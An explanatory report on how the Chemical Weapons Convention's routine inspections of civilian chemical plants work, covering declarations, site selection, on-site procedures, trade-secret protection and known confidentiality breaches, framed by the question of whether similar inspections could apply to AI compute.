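# Routine inspections of the chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and whether inspections of chip makers and data centers could last as well

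## The Convention and the place of industry inspections in it

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons entirely and provides for international inspections to check that its members comply. It opened for signature in Paris in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It has 193 members. Of the four United Nations members that have not joined, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed, and Israel signed but has not ratified. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the treaty.

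The current text, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, commits each member never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer chemical weapons, never to use them or make military preparations to use them, and never to help anyone else do so. Each member must also destroy the chemical weapons and weapons plants it has, and must not use riot control agents such as tear gas in warfare.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is unusual among treaties that ban weapons in how far it reaches into ordinary business. Since 1997, its inspectors have made thousands of visits to commercial chemical plants whose owners nobody suspected of wrongdoing. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors.

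### Who runs it

The Conference of the States Parties is the yearly meeting of all members, each of which has one vote. It adopts the budget, sets each member's share of it (the assessed contribution, which follows the United Nations scale), elects the Executive Council and appoints the Director-General. It tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If members still disagree after a further 24 hours of talks, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide.

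The Executive Council has 41 member states, elected for two years. It oversees the work between conferences and considers doubts about whether a state is complying with the Convention. Decisions of substance need two-thirds of the whole Council, or 28 votes. Seats are divided by region, but 16 go "as a rule" to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, so the governments whose firms have the most to lose from clumsy inspections nearly always have a seat.

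The Secretariat is the permanent staff under the Director-General, including the inspectors. Its members may not seek or take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them.

The Conference and the Council are political bodies, and rivalries between states are visible in both. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* (2025) accused Russia of repeated violations of the Convention and opposed its bid for one of three Eastern European seats on the Council. If the system keeps inspections separate from such disputes, it does so at a lower level, in the day-to-day work of the Secretariat.

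### Why the treaty reaches civilian plants

Thiodiglycol is a solvent in some inks and an ingredient of mustard gas, so whether a drum of it is part of a weapon depends on its use. A ban on the chemical would hurt ink makers, but a ban limited to shells and bombs would leave the ingredients unrestricted.

The drafters solved this by defining chemical weapons according to their purpose. Toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", so long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. Industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement are permitted. Article VI gives members an explicit right to make and trade toxic chemicals for these purposes, and in exchange obliges them to open the relevant plants to checks.

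The condition about types and quantities matters a lot in practice because inspectors cannot observe intentions. They can check this condition by comparing what a plant makes, how much of it, and where it goes with what its government has reported.

Because the Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, no list of chemicals can determine what counts as one. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, but using it to kill people is a violation. The lists, called schedules, set which chemicals and plants the OPCW checks, and how closely.

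### The schedules and their thresholds

Schedule 1 lists chemicals that have been used as weapons, or easily could be, and that have little or no peaceful use. It includes sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin. A state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Most production must take place in a single small facility that the state approves.

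Schedule 2 covers chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. The thresholds apply to processing and consumption as well as production, so a firm that only buys such a chemical and mixes it into something else can still fall under the rules.

Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may produce in bulk. One is phosgene, a lethal gas used in the First World War and now a routine ingredient in making medicines and pesticides. Only production counts toward the Schedule 3 site thresholds, so a pesticide maker that buys its phosgene does not have to declare its plant for using it.

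The last category, other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), consists of plants that synthesize unlisted organic chemicals above a set tonnage. The threshold is lower for plants that handle phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, since those elements occur in nerve agents and mustard gas. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. The Convention covers OCPFs because a plant making a harmless compound may have equipment that could make a dangerous one. Inspectors aim in particular to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemical is present.

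| Category | Example | Declaration required above (per year) | Inspection possible above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Any amount at the state's approved small-scale or protective facility; 100 g elsewhere | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2, toxic chemicals under a special threshold | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
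| Schedule 2, ingredients | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| OCPF, general | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes per site | 200 tonnes per site |
| OCPF with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | One such unlisted chemical | 30 tonnes per plant | 200 tonnes per plant |

Guidance for firms sometimes simplifies these figures. For example, India's National Authority (NACWC) describes inspection thresholds as generally ten times the declaration thresholds. This is correct for Schedule 2, but the multiple for Schedule 3 is under seven, and the two thresholds are the same for a general OCPF.

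### One declaration, from firm to The Hague

Suppose a British ink maker uses 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. That is above both the one-tonne threshold for declaration and the ten-tonne threshold for inspection. The OPCW goes through Britain's National Authority, an office in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, rather than writing to the firm. Every member must have a National Authority to collect the data and receive inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires the firm to supply the information and admit inspectors.

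The firm enters its figures in the National Authority's secure online database. For a Schedule 2 plant, the firm declares the names of the site and its owner, the address, what the plant does, and how much it could produce. It also declares the amounts produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and for what purpose.

The National Authority assembles the returns and sends them to The Hague through the OPCW's encrypted exchange. Reports on the past year are due within 90 days of its end, and forecasts for Schedule 2 and 3 sites are due at least 60 days before the new year. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), Britain sent its figures for 2024 on 18 March 2025 and its Schedule 2 and 3 forecast for 2026 on 23 September 2025. If a firm later adds to its plans, another notice is due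 at least five days before the new activity starts.

The Secretariat uses the declarations to choose sites for inspection. Other members can ask for a list of declared sites that gives their names, locations and chemicals, but not plant capacities or tonnages. Members also report national totals for each scheduled chemical, with imports and exports broken down by country, so the Secretariat can compare the exporter's figure with the importer's.

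Most of the sites open to routine inspection in Britain make no scheduled chemicals. In 2025 nine organizations declared Schedule 2 activity, none declared Schedule 3 production, and 66 declared large-scale production of unlisted organic chemicals, down from 153 in 1998. Another 253 reported smaller quantities for the national totals.

All of this depends on governments finding the firms. The proposal for India's implementing law, as reproduced by Indian Kanoon, required anyone engaged in relevant activity to register, and required the National Authority to check that declarations were accurate and complete. The Secretariat cannot pick an undeclared plant for routine inspection, and the treaty has a different instrument for that case.

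### The kinds of checking

For its first two decades, the OPCW's largest task was monitoring the destruction of members' stockpiles, with inspectors and instruments on site. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent that members had declared. That total excludes undeclared weapons. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported the discovery of dozens of munitions that the former Syrian government had not declared. Syria began destroying them under OPCW supervision in August 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

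Routine industry inspections fall under Article VI and involve no accusation. The Secretariat chooses which declared civilian sites to inspect. For Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs, it uses a weighted random draw, so its choices are hard to see as political.

A challenge inspection starts from an accusation. Any member can demand that inspectors visit any place on another member's territory, declared or not. The accused government has no right to refuse and may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three-quarters of all its members (31 states) judge the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The two governments in the dispute cannot vote.

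An investigation of alleged use looks into a claim that someone has used chemical weapons. If a member asks for help after an attack, the Director-General must open an investigation within 24 hours and aim to finish it within another 72 hours.

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect. Members have instead asked for ad hoc missions, which have gone to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. They can also take the milder formal step of requesting clarification through the Council, and the accused state must then answer within ten days. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France joined one such request in March 2026.

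The Convention's challenge inspections, meant for cases where one state openly suspects another, have never been used, while its routine inspections, which involve no accusation, have run for decades. The routine inspections may have lasted because states take their disputes to other channels. It may also be that inspectors have never had to report an adverse finding about a powerful state, in which case the calm record would be weaker evidence of durability than it looks.

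### Insulation and the ways it fails

Insulation here means the degree to which inspections go on as planned while the states concerned quarrel over other matters. It can be partial. A state might admit every team but slow each one down, or inspections might continue everywhere except in the one country where they matter most.

The most obvious way for an inspection to fail is for a government to refuse access. Article VI obliges members to let inspectors into declared plants, but a government can obstruct inspections without openly refusing them. By the end of May 2025, 20 members had either not replied about visas for inspectors or had sent unusable information, and 51 had not named the points of entry that the treaty requires. The OPCW warned that these gaps threaten short-notice missions. They look more like neglect than hostility, but a government in a dispute could easily block an inspection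 by never issuing the visas.

A member can withdraw with 90 days' notice, but it must cite extraordinary events "related to the subject-matter of this Convention". On paper, this excludes a dispute about trade or territory, although the state itself decides whether its reasons qualify. Members cannot expel one another, but the Conference can suspend a violator's rights.

A member can withhold its dues without announcing it, and it loses its vote only once its arrears equal two full years of dues. A large contributor can therefore hold back most of a year's payment without formal penalty. Inspections can be affected much sooner. The Director-General ordered a pause in operational activities from 1 December 2026 with about a quarter of that year's budget unpaid, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

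Weakening of the rules is harder to spot. A single negative vote defeats an amendment to the treaty's main articles. Technical changes to the annexes are easier to make. A Council recommendation passes if no member objects within 90 days, and otherwise goes to the Conference, where a two-thirds vote is enough. Members have used this procedure to tighten the rules, for example by adding four entries to Schedule 1 in 2020. But they also approve the inspection program and budget each year, and could shrink the program then without amending the treaty.

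Physical danger can stop inspectors even where the host wants them. The OPCW (2026) reported that Syria and the Secretariat agreed to postpone a 2025 visit to one military site because nobody could guarantee the team's security, and that the visit took place only in late January 2026. That March, a representative of the HALO Trust, a mine-clearance charity, told the Security Council that unexploded ordnance probably littered the bombed storage sites that inspectors still had to reach (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). These were weapons sites, but a war around a declared chemical plant would keep inspectors out too. Danger counts against insulation when a conflict between states causes it, but a pandemic that grounds inspectors everywhere does not.

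With failure defined this way, does the record show that routine inspections of chemical firms continued while their governments fell out with each other? If so, was this because of the treaty's design, the industry's interests, the low stakes of the visits, or something else? And would the same causes be present for AI compute, the specialized chips and data centers that firms use to train and run AI models?

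## What the treaty lets inspectors do at a chemical plant

A government that wanted to hinder routine inspections without leaving the Convention would have to do it at some step in the procedure, such as when the OPCW names its inspectors or when inspectors ask to see a building. The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, or Verification Annex, sets the rules for each step. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the annex is as binding as the treaty's articles.

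National Authorities have written guides that explain these rules to firms and escorts. The annex and the guides are good evidence of what states agreed to and what officials tell firms to expect, but weak evidence of what happens on site, because they contain no counts of late visas or refused questions, and the guides give only the host government's side. The guides also contain mistakes. For example, *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual for escort officers from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, correctly gives the maximum length of a Schedule 2 inspection as 96 hours in the text but gives it as 48 hours in a table.

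### Four kinds of routine inspection

| Category | Notice of a routine inspection | Longest inspection | What inspectors must verify | Facility agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before the team enters the country | No fixed limit; the facility agreement gives an estimate | The facility makes only the Schedule 1 chemicals it declared, in amounts that fit the declared need, and diverts none | Always |
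| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before the team reaches the plant | 96 hours | No undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals; amounts match the declaration; no diversion to weapons | Yes, unless the state and the Secretariat agree to do without |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before the team reaches the plant | 24 hours | Activities match the declaration; no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals | Only at the inspected state's request |
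| OCPF | 120 hours before the team reaches the plant | 24 hours | Activities match the declaration; no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals | Only at the inspected state's request |

*Verification*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, lists notice periods of 24, 48 and 120 hours, but they do not all end at the same point. For a Schedule 1 facility, the period ends when the team enters the country. The government then has up to 12 hours to bring the team to the site, so the facility can have about 36 hours' warning. The first inspection of a Schedule 1 facility requires 72 hours' notice, according to *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation for American firms.

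A facility agreement between the inspected state and the OPCW sets out how inspections will work at one site, including how often inspectors will come and how thoroughly they will look. The firm is not a party to it, although in the United States the firm can comment on the draft and watch the negotiations. Under the convention, inspectors and their hosts draft the agreement during a Schedule 2 site's first inspection, and the state and the OPCW should conclude it within 90 days.

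Inspectors use that first visit to judge how much risk the site poses. They consider how toxic its chemicals and products are, how much it stores, what it could produce, and how easily someone could convert the site to make toxic chemicals and fill containers with them. This assessment is useful for Schedule 2 sites because inspectors return to them. In British experience, they return every three to four years on average, compared with every two to three years for Schedule 1 sites.

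### How the Secretariat picks a site

Suppose a British firm makes 5,000 tonnes a year of ethyl acetate, a solvent used in nail varnish remover. Ethyl acetate is on none of the schedules, so the plant is an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF). Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Secretariat picks OCPFs to inspect by a random draw, weighted for fair geographical spread and for what it knows about each site. According to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for firms, the selection software also considers whether and when inspectors last visited. The Convention also provides for proposals from member states to count, on a basis to be agreed later.

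No Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or OCPF site may receive more than two routine inspections a year. Each country also has a combined limit for Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections, which is three plus 5 percent of the Schedule 3 and OCPF sites it has declared, or 20, whichever is lower.

| Declared Schedule 3 and OCPF sites | Three plus 5 percent | Ceiling per year | Average gap between visits to a site, if the OPCW uses the whole ceiling |
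|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 5 years |
| 300 | 18 | 18 | about 17 years |
| 1,200 | 63 | 20 | 60 years |

The gaps are averages, because the draw is weighted and some declared sites are too small to be inspected. If each of the 66 British organizations that declared large-scale production in 2025 had one site, Britain could receive at most six inspections a year, and the solvent maker's average chance of a visit would be at most one in eleven each year.

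The limit of 20 takes effect at 340 sites. Above that number, a country's industry can grow without receiving more inspections, so plants in countries with the largest chemical industries are the least likely to be inspected. The limit also gives large states some protection, because a hostile majority in the OPCW could not use this kind of inspection to flood a rival with visits. By the Indian authority's count, India reached the limit in 2014 and again in 2017, with 20 Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections each year.

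The country ceiling does not apply to Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 inspections, and neither it nor the limit per site restricts challenge inspections.

### Notice, and the names on the team

After the Secretariat picks the solvent plant, the Director-General must notify the British government at least 120 hours before the inspectors reach it. The notice lists the site, the airport, the arrival time and the name of every inspector. The National Authority must acknowledge the notice within an hour, and it telephones the firm immediately.

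Like any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, Britain may not try to remove anyone on the named team once it has received notice of an inspection. The Secretariat sends each member the names, nationalities and ranks of its inspectors in advance, and the member has 30 days to turn any of them down. A member can also object later to an inspector it has accepted. It need not give a reason, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days.

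Under these rules, a government cannot delay a particular visit by arguing about who is coming, but it can reject every inspector of a rival's nationality beforehand. The main limit is that a state must accept enough inspectors for the OPCW to staff and rotate its teams. If the Director-General thinks a state's refusals are hampering the work, the matter goes to the Executive Council, where the state's allies and rivals have votes.

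The inspectors are full-time OPCW employees. While they are in the country they have much the same immunities as diplomats, so the police may not arrest them or search their papers, and they can send coded messages to The Hague. A team usually has two to four inspectors, or up to six if they plan to take samples.

Governments use the notice period to prepare the firm. British officials will visit an OCPF beforehand if it asks, and India sends an advance team to help with the firm's presentation. A dishonest firm could use the same five days to move drums out of a warehouse, but rewriting a year of production, sales and stock records so that they all agreed would be much harder. Inspectors' access to records therefore matters a great deal.

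### When a firm refuses entry

In Britain, a firm that does not give inspectors enough access can be prosecuted under section 25 of the Chemical Weapons Act. Section 21 of India's 2000 Act makes it an offence to refuse, delay or obstruct an inspection.

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes to a firm before an inspection and asks for its consent. If the firm does not consent within four hours, the Bureau seeks an administrative warrant, which authorizes a regulatory inspection rather than a criminal search. The firm can withhold consent even if its site has a facility agreement.

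The government should send the owner written notice within six hours of hearing from the OPCW. Even if officials used all six hours and the firm then used all four of its hours, about 110 of the 120 hours would remain to obtain a warrant. At a Schedule 2 plant, only 38 of the 48 hours would remain.

The Bureau also provides the host team, the US officials who lead the American side of the inspection and stay with the inspectors throughout. If the inspectors ask to see an area or record and the firm objects, the team's leader decides whether the request is reasonable.

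Inspectors cannot get a warrant to enter a plant against a government's will. If a state kept a team out, the inspectors could only report it. The Director-General would then ask the state for clarification and, if that failed, take the case to the Executive Council.

### Arrival and briefing

A team bound for a British plant lands at one of six designated airports, while India receives every team in Delhi. In Britain, the escorts are usually two officials from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and a technical adviser from Porton Down, the government's defense laboratory. The team leader gives them the mandate, a document signed by the Director-General that names the site and the aims of the inspection. The escorts check passports against the notice. They also compare the equipment, which arrives in sealed bags, with the approved list and may exclude any item that does not match.

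The government may send representatives with the inspectors wherever they go, but the escorts must not delay or hinder them. The UK government says its escorts' job is to help the inspectors meet their legitimate needs and to keep them within the bounds of the Convention.

The inspectors know very little about the solvent plant when they arrive. An OCPF declaration gives the site's name, owner, address and main activities, an approximate number of plants, and a range for total production, so 5,000 tonnes is declared as "1,000 to 10,000 tonnes". The firm therefore begins with a briefing on its layout, products, safety rules and any scheduled chemicals it keeps. The briefing may last up to three hours, though one hour is usually enough. The inspectors then propose an inspection plan and discuss it with the firm and the escorts.

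An OCPF inspection can last up to 24 hours, plus the briefing and up to 24 hours afterwards to write up the preliminary findings, so a visit can take up to 51 hours. A longer inspection needs the host government's agreement. The inspectors could ask to work through the night, but according to the UK government they try to keep to the plant's normal hours.

### In the plant

The inspectors then look for signs that someone has made, or could make, a chemical much more dangerous than solvent. The UK government advises firms to have details ready about their corrosion-resistant reactors, operating temperatures and pressures, air filters, vapor detectors and high-security fencing. Inspectors typically ask to see control rooms, disused plants, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment. They also visit the first-aid room, where they may ask about the staff's qualifications and the medicines they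 keep, since a solvent factory would have to explain a stock of nerve agent antidote.

Inspectors focus on the plants that make the declared chemicals. Even there, the government may use managed access, which means hiding things unrelated to the inspection. If the inspectors want to see other parts of the site to clear up a doubt, they have to agree with the government on how much access they get.

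Access to records depends on the category of plant. The Convention's general rules entitle inspectors to any documents they consider relevant, but the rules for each category take precedence. At Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs, inspectors may see records only where the government agrees that this would help. At Schedule 2 plants, the government must provide access to records as appropriate to show that nobody has diverted the chemical.

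National rules can go further than the treaty. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires American firms in every category to show inspectors all the records behind their declarations. The UK government advises OCPFs to have production, purchase and dispatch records available, along with proof of the owner and address, such as a council tax or telephone bill. The Indian training manual describes an OCPF inspection as "usually in the nature of a site tour", with the two sides agreeing on access to records. But the Indian authority's summary, which has figures up to June 2024, includes a check of production, sales and purchase records and does not exempt OCPFs, so practice in India may be stricter than the manual's description.

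At a scheduled plant, inspectors use the records to calculate a mass balance. They add up what the plant bought and made, subtract what it used, sold, lost and threw away, and compare the result with what is left. A gap could mean that some of the chemical went somewhere it should not have. At an OCPF, inspectors check only that total production in the previous year falls within the declared range. If the solvent maker had produced 9,000 tonnes instead of 5,000, its declaration would still be correct, because both figures fall within the same range.

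Inspectors may also take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. In Britain the plant's own staff fill the containers while the inspectors and escorts watch, and the government may keep a portion of each sample. Analysis takes place on site where possible. A sample from an OCPF can go to an outside laboratory only if a doubt remains and the government agrees, and at least two OPCW-designated laboratories must then test it. The treaty's text makes sampling mandatory at Schedule 2 plants, but in practice inspectors take samples only occasionally, according to the UK government's guide.

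The inspectors' other powers are also limited. They may not operate the firm's equipment and must ask the staff to do it. They may ask for photographs, but someone from the firm or the government takes them. They can interview any employee, but only with a government representative present. The representative may object that a question is irrelevant, and if the team leader insists, the inspectors must put the question in writing. Before inspectors leave a British plant, the escorts check that the team has erased its hard drives and is not taking any documents without the firm's consent.

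If the host refuses an interview or leaves a question unanswered, the inspectors can record it in their report.

### Findings and open questions

The team has to present its preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing the inspection. The standard form has one column for what the firm declared and another for what the inspectors verified. The firm and the escorts see a draft first and can suggest corrections or point out sensitive information. The team leader and a government official then sign the document, but the official's signature only confirms that they have seen it. Inspectors don't give a pass or fail grade, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* for American firms.

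The final report is due within ten days of the inspection and is confidential. According to the UK government, the team leader first discusses the findings with supervisors in The Hague and may revise the report. The inspected state can add written comments. The report and comments must reach the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection.

The OPCW sorts discrepancies into three grades. The mildest, "gather further information", covers errors such as an outdated company name or a wrong number of plants. These are common, especially at OCPFs, and the firm usually corrects them in its next declaration. An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious, such as a plant that the firm should have declared but left out, or production figures that are far off. The government then has to send the OPCW a corrected declaration.

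An "uncertainty" means that inspectors could not do a mass balance because the records were too poor, or could not rule out Schedule 1 chemicals because they did not see enough of the site. Uncertainties are very rare. Britain says it receives about ten inspections a year of all kinds, and that most end without unresolved issues.

If the solvent maker locked a building and the inspectors recorded an uncertainty, Britain as a whole would come under suspicion of breaking the treaty. The government therefore has its own reasons to make the firm cooperate, and it has the power to prosecute.

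The Director-General would first ask the British government to clarify the matter. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council only if doubt remains or the facts suggest a violation. Until then, the Secretariat and the British government deal with the matter between themselves, and no other member has a formal say.

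## How the rules protect firms' trade secrets

Even when an inspection finds nothing wrong, the Secretariat and the inspected government keep most of what the inspectors learned confidential. Firms have good reason to want this. An inspector who visits the solvent maker's control room and reads its invoices could learn how hot its reactors run and who its customers are, which its rivals would like to know.

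The rules are in two documents. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, is part of the treaty. The Policy on Confidentiality, which the OPCW (2017) reissued with amendments, sets out the detailed procedures. Under both, inspectors may ask only for what they need to do their job, and they may not record anything they happen to learn that is unrelated to the treaty.

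### Who decides what is secret

Governments classify the information, and firms have to work through their governments. According to a handbook supplement from the OPCW (2008), a member state has final authority over how the information it provides is classified. The UK government asks the firm to agree to the classification of the inspectors' preliminary findings, and recommends the same level as the firm's declaration.

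| Level | Likely effect of a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Harm to the treaty, a state or a firm | Routine confidential letters, general reports on inspections |
| OPCW Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished details of production processes, inspection reports, facility agreements |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their results, process flow diagrams, customer lists with the quantities sold |

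A government can give its yearly declaration any of the three confidentiality levels, depending on how sensitive it thinks the declaration is. If it submits unlabeled information that looks confidential, the Director-General assigns a provisional level and asks the government to confirm it. During an inspection, inspectors must treat unlabeled sensitive information as Highly Protected unless the government decides otherwise.

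A classification lasts indefinitely unless the government sets an end date, and the Secretariat can lower it only with the government's written consent. The Secretariat has since introduced a fourth label, "OPCW Official", for material that is not confidential, according to the 2024 *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* by Odette Melono, then the OPCW's Deputy Director-General.

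### Who may see it and where it stays

A document's classification level determines how people must handle it. They may read it only if they need it for their work, however senior they are, and access to Highly Protected material requires written authorization case by case. The Secretariat must also give a government 30 days' notice before it clears an employee to see information about that country.

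Other governments also have a need to know, because each member is entitled to assure itself that the others are complying. The lists of declared sites that members can request leave out tonnages, but the OPCW's annex also includes the yearly declarations among the data that members should routinely receive. Other governments, as well as the Secretariat, may therefore see a firm's figures even when they are highly classified, but must protect them accordingly.

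Secretariat staff file information about plants under codes, so that a file does not directly identify the site. The system records who opened each confidential item and when. Employees normally need a senior colleague's consent to copy a Highly Protected document, and each copy has a number. Site plans, photographs and other documents that inspectors need only during a visit can stay locked up at the plant. This is probably a firm's best protection, because documents that are never sent to The Hague cannot be leaked from there.

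The OPCW may publish general information about how the treaty is working, but it needs a state's consent to publish anything about that state. The Director-General may give confidential information to an outside body, such as the United Nations, only if the state concerned consents or the Conference or Executive Council approves.

### Managed access at one plant

Suppose the solvent maker also has a pilot plant on its site, where it is testing a new catalyst that lets the reaction run at a lower temperature. The catalyst has nothing to do with chemical weapons, but the pilot plant has a reactor, and the inspectors want to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals.

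In the United States, firms have to identify their own secrets, and the Bureau of Industry and Security won't treat anything else as confidential business information. The solvent maker would tell its government escorts about the catalyst before the inspectors arrived, and again in the briefing.

The firm could then take the recipe out of the office, cover the catalyst feed and the temperature display, and log off the computers. It could ask for only one inspector to enter, or plan a route that avoids the most sensitive equipment. Dust on an inspector's sleeve could reveal what the catalyst is made of. Under the OPCW's policy, inspectors may have to change clothes, clean their instruments or, as a last resort, leave equipment behind.

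In return, Britain has to show that the site complies with the treaty. The firm could leave the outside of the reactor, the pipes, the ventilation and the waste drums uncovered, and explain in general terms what goes in and what comes out. If that was not enough, the inspectors could ask for a sample from the waste line and test it only for scheduled chemicals. This would give them evidence about whether the reactor was making nerve agent without revealing the catalyst.

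For records, the UK government suggests "random selective access", in which the inspectors choose a building, a filing cabinet or a set of documents, and the firm may black out unrelated secrets. Suppose the firm has 200 invoices and has forged ten of them to hide a diversion. If the inspectors pick 20 at random, they have about a 66 percent chance of picking at least one forgery. With 40, the chance is about 90 percent. The method can still fail if the inspectors don't recognize the forgery or if the firm removed invoices from the file beforehand. Cross-checks such as the mass balance at scheduled plants help cover these gaps.

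The UK government advises firms to use these measures sparingly. A plant that covers everything will look suspicious and get more requests, and the inspectors may record an "uncertainty" against Britain.

The host and the inspectors may also disagree about what is relevant. The host controls access, so it can keep an area closed and accept the consequences. But if the inspectors still consider a fact relevant after full consultation, the host may not object when they include it in their preliminary findings. Other information that the host considers confidential may leave the site only if the host consents or the inspectors have given the host a copy.

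### Chemical analysis that reports only listed chemicals

A sample from the pilot plant could reveal much more than whether the firm makes weapons. It might contain the product, leftover raw materials, by-products and traces of the catalyst, and a good chemist could infer much of the recipe from them.

The OPCW's main instrument for on-site analysis is a gas chromatograph connected to a mass spectrometer. An inspector injects a small amount of prepared sample, and a stream of gas carries it through a long, thin, heated tube. Different compounds come out at different times. As each one emerges, the instrument hits it with electrons, which break many of its molecules into charged fragments, and measures the masses and amounts of the fragments. The pattern of fragments helps identify the compound.

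Software then compares each compound's pattern, and the time it took to come out, with a library of known compounds. The inspectors use a program called AMDIS, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed with the Convention in mind. The library, the OPCW Central Analytical Database, holds data on scheduled chemicals and related compounds. The OPCW still updates it, and CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* lists a report on a September 2026 meeting of the group that checks new entries.

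The software would ordinarily show the inspector everything in the sample, but in "blinded" mode it shows only matches with the library of relevant chemicals. The instrument still measures the solvent, the by-products and anything else that passes through the tube, but the inspector doesn't see those results. If nothing matches, the inspector learns only that the analysis found no listed chemical.

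Some results are unclear because two compounds can break into similar fragments, so a harmless by-product may resemble a nerve agent ingredient. The inspectors can run the sample again or prepare it differently. The host can also show them the hidden data behind the doubtful match, which would reveal more of the recipe but might clear the firm on the spot. If doubt remains, a sample can go to outside laboratories under the conditions described earlier. The laboratories must sign secrecy agreements and destroy or return the samples afterward. If no one can resolve the doubt, the inspectors may have to report an uncertainty.

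Blinded analysis also cannot alert an inspector to a dangerous compound that is missing from the library. A search limited to the schedules would have ignored Novichok nerve agents until members added them to Schedule 1 in 2020. Gas chromatography also can't detect ricin, because ricin is a large protein that won't pass through the tube as a vapor. A clean result is therefore good evidence that the sample contained none of the chemicals the method can find, but weaker evidence that the plant is harmless.

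### When somebody talks

Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, but the treaty's ban on disclosing confidential information has no end date. A former inspector who sold a process diagram in the sixth year after leaving would still be violating the ban, but perhaps not the agreement, and a prosecutor might want to use the agreement in court.

If Britain alleged that an inspector had leaked the catalyst recipe, the Director-General would have to investigate. The solvent maker could not trigger an investigation by itself, but Britain could nominate the company's representatives for the investigators to consult. If the inspector still worked for the OPCW, the Director-General could discipline them under the staff rules. The penalties for former staff are a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, and the loss of entitlements such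 as money from the staff provident fund.

If a serious breach causes damage, the Director-General can also waive an inspector's immunity so that a national court can hear the case. The treaty exempts the OPCW from liability, and the policy leaves any compensation to governments, so a firm could not count on recovering its losses.

If Britain was dissatisfied with the Director-General's report, it could take the dispute to the Confidentiality Commission. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) lists the commission's 20 members, four from each of five regions, who serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms. The current members include nationals of China, Iran, Russia and Britain.

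The Commission tries mediation first, usually through a committee of five with one member from each region. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations and can refer the matter to the Conference. It can impose a binding decision in a dispute between two states if both agree. A dispute between Britain and the OPCW would therefore probably end in a settlement or a political argument.

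### The record of breaches

There is no publicly known case of an OPCW inspector leaking a chemical firm's trade secrets, or of the Confidentiality Commission deciding a real dispute. In her 2024 statement, Melono described a mock dispute that members would work through with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which acts as the Commission's registry, but she mentioned no real case. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a firm might never discover a leak, or might discover one and keep quiet. The Commission's yearly reports to the Conference are better evidence, because they must include the number of disputes it has resolved.

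The clearest established breach involved an OPCW fact-finding mission that went to Syria in April 2018 to investigate an alleged chemical attack in Douma. An OPCW employee gave the mission some support and made an inventory of its Highly Protected information on two gas cylinders found there. The *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (OPCW, 2020) calls him Inspector A. From August 2018, against instructions, he enlisted university professors to help him write his own assessment of the cylinders. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but a forensic analysis found Highly Protected documents and images on it.

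In May 2019 a website published Inspector A's assessment, which questioned whether the cylinders had fallen from the air. The Director-General opened an investigation that July. Melono (2020), in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Briefing*, said she led it with the help of two outside investigators. They interviewed 29 people, but Inspector A and a second former inspector refused to cooperate. The investigation concluded that both men had disclosed confidential information to people with no need to know it, but could not establish who had given the assessment to the website.

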